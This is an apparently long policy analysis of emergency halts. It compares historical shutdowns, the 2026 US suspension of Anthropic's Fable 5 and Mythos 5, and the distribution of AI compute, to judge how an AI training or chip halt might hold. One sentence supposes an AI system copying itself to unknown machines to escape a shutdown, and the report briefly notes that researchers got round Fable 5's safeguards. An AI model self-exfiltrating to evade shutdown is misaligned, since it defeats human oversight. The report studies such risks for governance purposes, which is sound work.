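The CAA had been working on a new limit since the Friday, and ministers had already agreed to the three bands when the planes took off. Walsh's gamble probably affected the hour of the reopening more than the decision to reopen. The total cost of the closure had a larger effect. Iceland's authorities had been asking airlines for years to find out how much ash an engine could tolerate, but nobody had done it. With the industry losing hundreds of millions of dollars a day, regulators and engine makers agreed on a limit in five days.

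The new limit made later halts narrower. When ash above 2 milligrams drifted back over parts of the UK in early May, airports closed in Scotland, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, but there was no blanket shutdown. On 18 May the CAA doubled the limit to 4 milligrams for airlines that could show they were able to operate safely.

### Bans that spread from country to country

No central authority directed the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, less than five months after a similar crash in Indonesia. China grounded its 96 aircraft the next day, and Indonesia followed nine hours later. About two dozen aviation authorities acted on 12 March and more than thirty on 13 March. The FAA at first reaffirmed that the aircraft was airworthy, and Boeing's chief executive told President Trump it was safe, but the United States grounded it on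 13 March. Within eight days of the crash, all 387 aircraft in service had stopped carrying passengers.

Pressure against the grounding therefore came before the American order and failed. One reason may be that each new ban made holding out less useful. An airline that kept flying the MAX could not land it in Europe or China, and its passengers had begun to ask which plane they were boarding. In a halt to AI training, holding out could become more useful as others stop, since each developer that stops leaves a larger advantage to any that continues.

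The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months in the United States and until January 2023 in China. It cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, or some $32 million a day over the American grounding. Airlines lost more than ten times as much each day at the height of the 2010 volcanic ash crisis, whereas during the MAX grounding they could still fly other aircraft. The FAA lifted its order after Boeing changed the flight-control software and the agency approved new pilot training.

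Travel bans against the Omicron variant of the coronavirus spread almost as quickly. South African scientists announced the variant on 25 November 2021. Britain stopped flights from six southern African countries at noon the next day, and dozens of governments followed within about a week. The US ban on foreigners coming from eight countries took effect on 29 November. By 28 November, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, was demanding that governments lift the bans.

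Airlines and border officials largely complied with the bans, but the virus had already spread beyond the countries they covered. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before any of the bans existed. Britain removed the last countries from its list on 15 December, after 19 days, because the variant was spreading at home. The United States followed on 31 December. These halts would have failed even with full compliance. An AI shutdown would be in the same position if the system had copied itself to unknown machines before the order went out.

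### Voluntary restraint

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. They also proposed a conference for early 1975 to decide what to do next, and it took place that February at Asilomar in California. By then James Watson, who had signed the letter, wanted to drop the restrictions. Most participants preferred to let the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and the moratorium ended after seven months.

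Berg later recalled that the moratorium held everywhere. No violation has come to light, but an outsider would have had trouble noticing one. In early 1977 a San Francisco group trying to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the new US rules did not yet permit. The public learned of it months later.

The 2012 pause in research on H5N1 bird flu was planned for 60 days and lasted 369. Two teams had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced that they would stop such work to allow time to explain its benefits and for governments to review their rules. The governments needed longer than 60 days, and when some researchers wanted to resume by the summer, Anthony Fauci, whose institute funded much of the work in the United States, urged them to wait. The researchers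 ended the pause on 23 January 2013, though those with American funding had to wait for new federal rules.

States can also restrain themselves without a treaty. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same, while both countries and Britain negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it, and all three countries then stopped testing. The moratorium continued even after France, which had made no such commitment, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and although many American military officials and weapons scientists had opposed it from the start.

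The moratorium on nuclear testing ended at the end of August 1961, when the Soviet government announced that it would resume tests. It set off the first explosion on 1 September and more than fifty others within about ten weeks. A series on that scale requires long preparation, which Soviet planners had kept secret. The United States needed two weeks to resume testing underground and nearly eight months to begin a full series in the atmosphere.

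The Soviet tests of November 1958 gave the Soviet Union little it did not already have, so Eisenhower could overlook them. The 1961 breach was more serious because the Soviet Union was ready to test before the United States was. A party to an AI training halt would face the same difficulty if it let its teams and equipment disperse while a rival kept a training run ready to start.

### How the eight halts compare

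| Halt | Who had to comply | Visibility of a violation | Cost during the halt | Agreement on the danger | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | Thousands of pilots | Immediate, on radar | About $340 million a day to major airlines | Very broad | Security checks at each airport |
| US banks, 1933 | All US banks | High | Nearly all payments | Broad | A licence for each bank |
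| Volcanic ash, 2010 | Airlines and over 20 states | Immediate, on radar | Up to $400 million a day to airlines | Airlines dissented within days | No ash, later a density limit |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 59 airlines | High | About $32 million a day to Boeing | The US dissented for two days | Approved repairs and training |
| Omicron, 2021 | Airlines and border officials | High for flights, low for the virus | Heavy for southern Africa | Disputed | Usually none |
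| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small number of laboratories | Low | Delayed research | Fairly broad among specialists | A conference |
| H5N1, 2012 | A small number of laboratories | Low | Delayed research | Disputed | Public discussion and new rules |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three states | High in the atmosphere, low for small underground tests | Little money, but a feared military loss | Disputed | Progress in treaty talks |

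The number of people who had to comply mattered less than one might expect. Thousands of pilots obeyed within hours because they could not fly normally without clearance from a controller. The nuclear moratorium had only three parties, but each could end it alone.

How easily violations could be detected also does not predict which halts held. As far as anyone knows, biologists kept to both of their pauses even though cheating would have been easy. They belonged to a small community, lost little by waiting and needed the goodwill of journals and funders. Competing AI companies have fewer of these reasons to comply, so the biologists' record probably overstates how well a voluntary AI halt would hold.

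The daily cost of a halt is the best guide to when pressure to end it began. Pressure began after two days in 2001 and 2010, when airlines had grounded fleets and bills to pay, but took months to begin among the bird flu researchers. The exception is the bank holiday, which stopped nearly all payments but met little resistance, perhaps because the panic before it had been worse and Roosevelt had announced that it would last only days.

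A stated condition for ending a restriction helped most when the people under the restriction could meet it themselves. In 2001 an airport could install new checks and report them the same morning, so its managers could work on reopening instead of lobbying. Airlines had no similar option under the original ash rule because they could not remove the ash, so they attacked the rule.

### Why the halts ended

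Each of these halts ended when people found a tolerable way to live with a danger that had not simply gone away. That is usually what people mean when they say a halt ended because the danger had passed. On 13 September 2001 nobody could be certain that no more hijackers were waiting, but flights resumed because airports had added a safeguard that officials considered good enough. Likewise, the banks reopened, the MAX flew again after repairs, and recombinant DNA research resumed under graded rules.

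To identify the role of cost, we can ask whether a halt would have ended on the same day if it had cost nothing. The ash closure would almost certainly have lasted longer, because regulators would have followed their guidance and waited for clear air. By contrast, the FAA kept the MAX on the ground for 20 months despite Boeing's losses, so the safety condition seems to have determined when the grounding ended. The 2001 airspace closure falls between the two, since the FAA might have waited longer than two days if no airlines had been near bankruptcy.

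The cost of a halt can therefore end it without anyone admitting so, by pushing officials to relax the safety standard. This is sometimes justified. The zero-ash rule was probably too strict, and financial pressure brought that to light. But in an AI emergency, officials would be setting the standard for the first time while companies lost money every hour, and they would have less evidence than the engine makers had.

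In the other two cases, the Omicron bans lapsed because the variant had already arrived, and the nuclear moratorium ended because one party saw more to gain from testing. Safety standards and daily losses had little to do with either ending.

Halts also tend to outlast their announced length. Four of the eight came with one, and all four overran.

| Halt | Announced length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
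| UK airspace, 2010 | 6 hours | 5 days and 10 hours |
| US banks, 1933 | 4 days | 7 days |
| H5N1 research | 60 days | 369 days |
| Nuclear tests | 1 year | 2 years and 10 months |

The smallest overrun was 75%. A two-week AI halt that overran by the same percentage would last three and a half weeks, and one that overran by the same percentage as the bird flu pause would last about three months. This supports the view that planners should worry about the weeks after the announced end. However, this is only four cases, and a halt has to last its announced term before anyone can extend it.

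### Halts that failed within days

All eight cases are famous, and halts usually become famous by succeeding. A list that also included shorter and less successful attempts, which are easy to forget, would make short halts look much more fragile. In February 2026 the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, without warning and lifted the closure within hours. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no major laboratory did. In September 2016 the United States and Russia arranged a truce in Syria that had to hold for seven days before the two countries would begin military cooperation. The Syrian army declared the truce over on the seventh day.

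The record of civil-war ceasefires is closer to complete, because researchers have tried to include the failures too. These ceasefires also resemble a chip shutdown in that the fighters are already in place with their weapons, so a party that wants to defect needs no new supplier or route.

Sticher (2021), in *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts*, presents survival estimates from a study with Govinda Clayton that sorts written ceasefires into three classes. A cessation of hostilities is only a promise to stop fighting, a preliminary ceasefire adds arrangements such as monitoring, and a definitive ceasefire also covers disarmament and a political settlement. If a ceasefire ends at the first battle death, which is close to this report's notion of a first breach, almost 70% of cessations of hostilities ended within three months, compared with 50% of preliminary and 30%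 of definitive ceasefires.

These estimates don't give survival by the day, but they allow a rough calculation for the first fortnight. Taking three months as 90 days and the failure rate for bare promises as 70%, the chance of failure within 14 days is

1 − 0.3^((14/90)^k)

where k is again the shape of the risk over time. With a constant hazard rate (k = 1) the result is 17%. It rises to 38% if the risk is concentrated at the start (k = 0.5) and falls to 3% if the risk grows (k = 2). The corresponding figures at a constant rate are 10% for preliminary ceasefires and 5% for definitive ones. Even 5% is about twice the 2.6% that follows from the hypothetical embargo with a median life of one year.

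Some of these endings were not failures, because the study also counts a ceasefire as over when the parties replace it with a new one. In the main analysis, which seems to use a threshold of 25 deaths, 147 of 190 ceasefires ended, or 73 if only endings through violence are counted. Some truces also had a planned end, for a holiday or a delivery of aid, but Sticher found that leaving these out did not change the comparison between the three classes.

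The data also make ceasefires look sturdier than they are because the 190 agreements are all written. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) counts 2,202 ceasefires between 1989 and 2020, including verbal and one-sided declarations. An order given in the first hours of an AI emergency might resemble those declarations more than a negotiated text. The dataset records end dates, so it could supply the daily survival figures missing here.

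Warring parties are also a harsh comparison for AI companies, because they have been killing each other. The study is therefore more useful for comparing ceasefires with one another. In the main analysis, each additional pair of warring parties raised the hazard rate by about 44%. Preliminary ceasefires had a hazard rate about 52% lower than bare promises to stop fighting. Monitoring may explain only part of that difference, because parties that agree to it may already be more willing to stop. Definitive ceasefires with monitoring ended sooner than those without it, and Sticher suspects that negotiators include monitoring in the agreements they least expect to last.

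## What happened when AI services were switched off

Governments have already cut off access to leading AI services for weeks at a time. Italy blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT in April 2023, and in June 2026 the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The records are detailed enough to show how quickly one company obeyed a government and where users went next.

### From order to shutdown

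Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

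*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, in talks that lasted hours on Friday 12 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic replied that the bypass was simple and that other available models could do the same. Fortune (2026) reports that officials were not persuaded, and the models stayed up.

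The written order, an export control directive, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Reports differ on how long the shutdown took, partly because some give the 90-minute deadline that the government set by telephone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says when the order arrived but not when the shutdown happened, so the interval has to be estimated from other records. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's public status notice, is timestamped 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. If that is in UTC, as it appears to be, Anthropic posted the notice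 at 8:50 p.m. Eastern, about three and a half hours after the order.

The models were still running at that point. Willison (2026), a programmer, had full access at 9:01 p.m. and set up a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last answered just before 9:58 p.m. and returned an error at 9:59 p.m. Willison therefore lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the written order and almost nine hours after the telephone call. Anthropic may have cut off other customers earlier or later. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that Anthropic also had to ask Amazon's cloud service, which resold the models, to revoke access in all regions.

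That is about as long as it took to clear American airspace in 2001, on the slower of the two accounts. The halt was quick partly because few people had to agree to it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). For an international halt, several governments would have to find such a power at the same time, because a Chinese developer would have no reason to obey a letter from the US Commerce Department.

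The speed of the shutdown also depended on legal force. Anthropic turned down a national security request from its own government and complied only when ordered to. It publicly called the order a misunderstanding. A halt that relied on voluntary cooperation would have failed that afternoon.

Anthropic had little physical work to do. It stopped serving two models and kept the rest running, so it didn't need to turn off any chips. Nothing in its description of the order concerns training new models. Compliance was also easy to check, since anyone with an account could do what Willison did, but there is no equally simple test for a covert training run.

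### Pressure to lift the order

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 0 | Anthropic complies but disputes the order in public |
| 15 June | 3 | Shares in the Chinese developer Z.ai rise by over 30% |
| 16 June | 4 | Press reports describe Japan and South Korea looking for alternatives |
| 18 June | 6 | Members of Congress reportedly ask for the order's legal and technical basis |
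| 23 June | 11 | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | 14 | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | 18 | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | 19 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

In the flight halts of 2001 and 2010, airlines took about two days to start objecting. Anthropic was already arguing with officials before the AI halt began. In a statement that evening, it warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Other American developers therefore had reason to worry too, although the order did not apply to them.

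The order made suppliers outside American control more attractive abroad. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Z.ai launched a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, with a pointed remark about frontier models that can suddenly become unavailable. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. The founder of Upstage, a South Korean AI company, called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". These reactions could not have defeated the June suspension, because a country cannot build its own frontier model in three weeks. But they could weaken the next one if more of the world's users have by then come to rely on models that Washington cannot switch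 off.

Pressure within the United States took longer to build. Tech Jacks Solutions described a letter sent to Lutnick by members of both parties on 18 June, but had not confirmed who signed it. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company argued it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and that the government had exceeded its powers.

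The legal argument was serious. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring a licence for particular exports, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the order treated remote use of a model as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was even considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

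Even so, the order was in force for 11 days before anyone sued, and the department lifted it a week after that. Doubtful legal authority may therefore matter less to a two-week halt than to a long one. Judges can block an order within days once someone requests an injunction, but Legion had so far only signalled that it would.

The suspension ended much as the airspace closures and the bank holiday had, with a new safeguard and a promise. Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Sobhan, Lutnick's letter lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to impose the controls again.

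It is hard to tell how much the new classifier mattered. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company also says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the danger had changed little between 12 and 30 June, and the commitments may have been worth more to the government than the technical fix. Anthropic had its own reasons to settle, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale. The fix, the lawsuit and the negotiations fell within the same 18 days, so the timing doesn't show how much each one mattered.

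### Where Fable 5's users went

Most of the users who can be traced moved to Anthropic's next-best model. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension as a natural experiment, following 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. The study tracked them through their public pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to a pull request crediting the Claude model involved.

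Before the shutdown, 82.3% of these programmers' Claude-credited pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. The 0.9% were not necessarily breaches of the suspension, since a pull request can contain code written days earlier. After access returned, only 26.9% named Fable 5.

That last figure may not show a lasting loss, because several other things changed at the same time. Until 7 July, subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Anthropic had released another new model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June, and the new classifier was blocking more harmless coding requests than before. The 82.3% also came from three launch days, when people were trying out a new product.

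The study's percentages cover only work that credits Claude, so users who left Anthropic altogether hardly show up in them. As a partial check, Hua reports that Claude-credited work made up 16.5% of all these programmers' pull requests in the launch days and 6.7% during the suspension, the same share as before the launch. This gives no sign that they used Claude less than they had in early June. But the great majority of their pull requests credited no Claude model, and for those Hua can't tell which AI system the programmers used, if any.

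Losing Fable 5 did the programmers little visible harm. They each opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. The share merged, or accepted into a project, within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. The merged share is a crude measure of productivity because, in a sample that Hua examined more closely, the programmers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, and well over 90% of their work was already being merged before the launch.

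Most users probably lost little each day, which helps to explain why the suspension met so little resistance from them. In other fields, daily losses were the best guide to when pressure to end a halt began. Here, users could fall back on a model from the same company, in the same tool, that scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test, and they had had only three days to build anything on Fable 5. If a halt covered every strong model after months of use, they would have no such fallback and much more to lose.

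A restriction is also less effective when users have an easy fallback. Anthropic maintained throughout that other models could do what the bypass had made Fable 5 do. If that is right, and if the order was meant to keep this capability from foreign hackers, then material leakage began in the first hour, without any breach. Officials disagreed. They thought the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, and in their view the order achieved its purpose for as long as the models were off.

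### Traffic to rival models

Evidence on who left for other companies comes mainly from gateways, which let software developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. *Quantitative Analysis*, written shortly after the suspension, uses daily traffic data from OpenRouter, one of the largest gateways. The table gives some of the paper's figures for weekly traffic shares, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

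| Week | Anthropic | GLM (Z.ai) | DeepSeek | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 4.5% |

Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6% in two weeks, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. The same data give several reasons to doubt this.

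The launch of Fable 5 raised Anthropic's share in the week of 9 June, which makes the later drop look larger. Measured from the week before, Anthropic lost 1.5 percentage points instead of 3.1. Its traffic grew over the month, but other suppliers' traffic grew faster. OpenRouter handled about 24 trillion tokens in the first week of June, of which Anthropic's share was roughly 4.6 trillion. In the last week of June, with Fable 5 still off, Anthropic handled 5.63 trillion, over a fifth more.

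GLM's starting share of zero is also misleading, because the daily figures show that an older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. The weekly percentages match the traffic of GLM-5.2 alone, so they seem to omit GLM-5.1. With both models included, GLM's share still rose substantially, from just under 2% to about 7%.

The main difficulty is that GLM-5.2 became available on 16 June, four days after the order. It was a strong new coding model at about a tenth of Fable 5's price and would have won customers even without the suspension. From 13 to 15 June, Fable 5 was off and GLM-5.2 had not yet reached the gateway, so users switching to GLM would have had to use the older model. That model's traffic on the three days was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, all below its usual level. Two of the days fell on a weekend, but traffic was also below normal on the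 Monday. GLM's traffic rose only on the day its new model appeared, which suggests that the release did more than the suspension to bring in customers.

Data from a second gateway support this reading. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that Fable 5, in its first four days, received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, so there was demand to redirect. GLM-5.2's daily traffic then grew about fiftyfold between 16 June and the end of the month. But open-weight models had been gaining share for months, rising from 11% of Vercel's tokens in April to 29% in June. Anthropic's share of customers' spending was 61% in June, down from 65% in May but about the same as in April. Vercel reports spending only by month, so these figures can't show what happened after 12 June.

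The suspension therefore reduced Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic by at most about three percentage points in two weeks, and may not have reduced it at all. Customers of a gateway can switch suppliers by changing a setting, so they are probably among the quickest users to leave. Anthropic kept most of them because it could offer them other models. If a government had switched off all of one company's models, far more traffic would have had to move, and rivals' models would have been available the same evening.

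### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The Italian case is older and involved a much weaker model, but it is the only one in which users could gain by evading the restriction. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train it. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

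*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Austria and France had no ban, so any change that occurred only in Italy could be an effect of the ban, if programmers in the three countries would otherwise have behaved alike. The paper mainly measured releases, which are finished versions of software that programmers publish.

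On the first two working days of the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were 1.2 percentage points less likely to publish a release, a fall of about half from the normal rate of 2.4% a day. From the third working day the difference was no longer significant.

Italians looked for ways round the ban. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches for VPNs in Italy rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale, then fell back over the next three days. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9% higher across the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers lost two days finding a way round the ban and then went back to work.

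The evidence that the restriction decayed within three working days is weak. Broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change, nor did releases by users who listed no organisation. The two economists have since replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), in which they added Spain to the comparison, raised the sample to more than 36,000 users and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Italian programmers resolved fewer reported problems, but less experienced ones became more productive, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. The economists now call the evidence of circumvention tentative because they have no daily data on how many people used a VPN.

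A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%. The researchers followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. They attribute the difference from Kreitmeir and Raschky's result to their longer study period, since a few days are too short to capture a cycle of writing, testing and revising code.

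The 6.4% loss suggests that some people got round the ban within a day or two and many others never did. If everyone had evaded it by the first Wednesday, there would have been little left to lose over the following weeks. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs or rival AI tools could have distorted their estimate, and consider it unlikely. According to the 2024 paper, many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so the people with the most work to do may have been the least able to evade the ban. The first breach in Italy therefore probably came within hours, but material leakage may not have occurred at all in four weeks.

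A VPN worked in Italy because ChatGPT was still running in other countries. It would have been useless against the June 2026 shutdown, in which Anthropic removed the models for all users in all countries. The American order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality, so the restriction became much broader than the government had asked for and much harder to evade. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreign nationals, they could have tried false identities, borrowed accounts and American resellers. Once a company has switched a model off everywhere, users who still want its abilities have to find another model that has them, unless someone outside the company already has a copy of the weights and enough chips to run the model.

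## Where AI computing power sits and how soon a defector could start

A government has to know who holds AI chips before it can switch them off. The fullest public figures come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that estimates ownership from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that would have the same combined peak speed. On this measure, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

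### Owners, users and countries

Google owns the most AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it had about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity rented abroad.

Shares by country differ a little from shares by owner, because companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between China's 5% share by owner and its 10% share by country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or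 roughly 3% of the world's stock. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese systems as a lower bound, since they cover only verified systems.

About 18% of the world's AI compute is therefore in other countries. Europe has around 5%, according to a rough figure in *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario project.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that develop the strongest models, rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. That adds up to 6.1 million.

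Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation, so the five labs were using roughly 40 to 50% of them. Smaller developers used some of the rest, and some ran models for biology, robotics or advertising. A complete chip shutdown would stop all of this, including the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. A training halt would affect much less. In 2025, for example, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and the other half for research and training.

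### The largest data centres

The table shows Epoch AI's latest figures for the five largest AI data centres it knows of. IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
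| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

All five are in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Colossus 2 has 18 times as much compute.

Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts, and the five largest have 28% of that power. The tracked sites hold less than half of the world's compute. In September, when the database covered 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put their share at 44%. If the other 56% sat in sites of the same average size, there would be about 110 more sites. The true number is probably several times higher, because large sites are the easiest to find. The owners know where the untracked sites are, but a foreign government checking on them might not.

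Any list of sites also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, and the total stock roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, a register of chips compiled a year ago would miss two-thirds of today's chips. Even during a two-week halt, normal deliveries would add about 4% to the world's stock unless the halt covered them too.

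### How many would have to comply

The ownership estimates are good enough to count the parties needed for half of the world's compute, but not for 90% or 99%.

| Share of compute | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Three or four | One, the United States |
| 90% | Unknown; the five American giants and all Chinese owners reach only about 76% | The United States, China and probably several others |
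| 99% | Unknown | Unknown |

Google's 25% leaves 46% for the other four large American companies, an average of 11.5% each. Google and the two largest of those four would therefore hold at least 48%. Three companies may be enough, and four certainly would be if the estimates are right.

A halt covering 90% of AI computing power would need owners whom Epoch AI mostly doesn't name. Its *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of compute in a category called "Other" and treats all Chinese buyers as one group. The American giants and the Chinese owners together would leave the halt 14 percentage points short. Closing that gap would take 14 more companies if each held 1%, or 140 if each held 0.1%. Counting governments is a little easier, because the United States and China together have about 82% and would need partners with almost half of the rest.

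We can't meaningfully count how many owners hold 99% of AI compute, because some chips are hidden. Epoch estimates, with a 90% range, that China has between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of smuggled compute. Even the low end is about 1.5% of the 20 million sold, so orders to every known owner might still leave more than 1% of all compute uncovered.

These counts apply to a chip shutdown. A halt to frontier training would at first involve far fewer organizations, namely the five American labs and their nearest Chinese rivals. The list would grow if others assembled enough chips to train frontier models too.

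### How concentration helps and hurts

Because so few companies own most of the chips, a government could reach a large share of them with a few orders. It could also stop an uncooperative developer that rents its chips by ordering their owner to cut it off. For instance, SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI as users. One order to SpaceXAI would affect all three. The United States can reach some chips because they are on its territory and others because an American company owns them abroad, so its legal reach is probably wider than 72%.

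Concentration also makes each refusal more serious. In the earlier example of a hundred equal operators, one holdout kept 1% of the chips running. If Google held out, it would have a quarter of the world's compute, almost three times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A holdout's size matters less if the aim is to contain one AI system that needs only a small site, but it matters a lot for training. Epoch estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 has, could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. A halt could therefore cover more than 90% of the world's compute and still fail if the rest belonged to one well-equipped developer.

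The same amount of computing power would be harder to use for training if thousands of small owners held it. This protection is weakening, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so that several groups of around 5,000 chips could do a large run together.

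The biggest possible defector is the US government. If it joined a halt and later withdrew, about 72% of the world's compute could come back into use at once, and no combination of other countries could make up for that.

### Whether Washington could act without preparation

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in summer 2026, makes the strongest claim about speed. It argues that the US government could require American companies to slow frontier development today "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". The simplest version would make companies use their compute only to serve outside customers. Any chips they didn't need for that would stay idle, so none would be available for frontier training.

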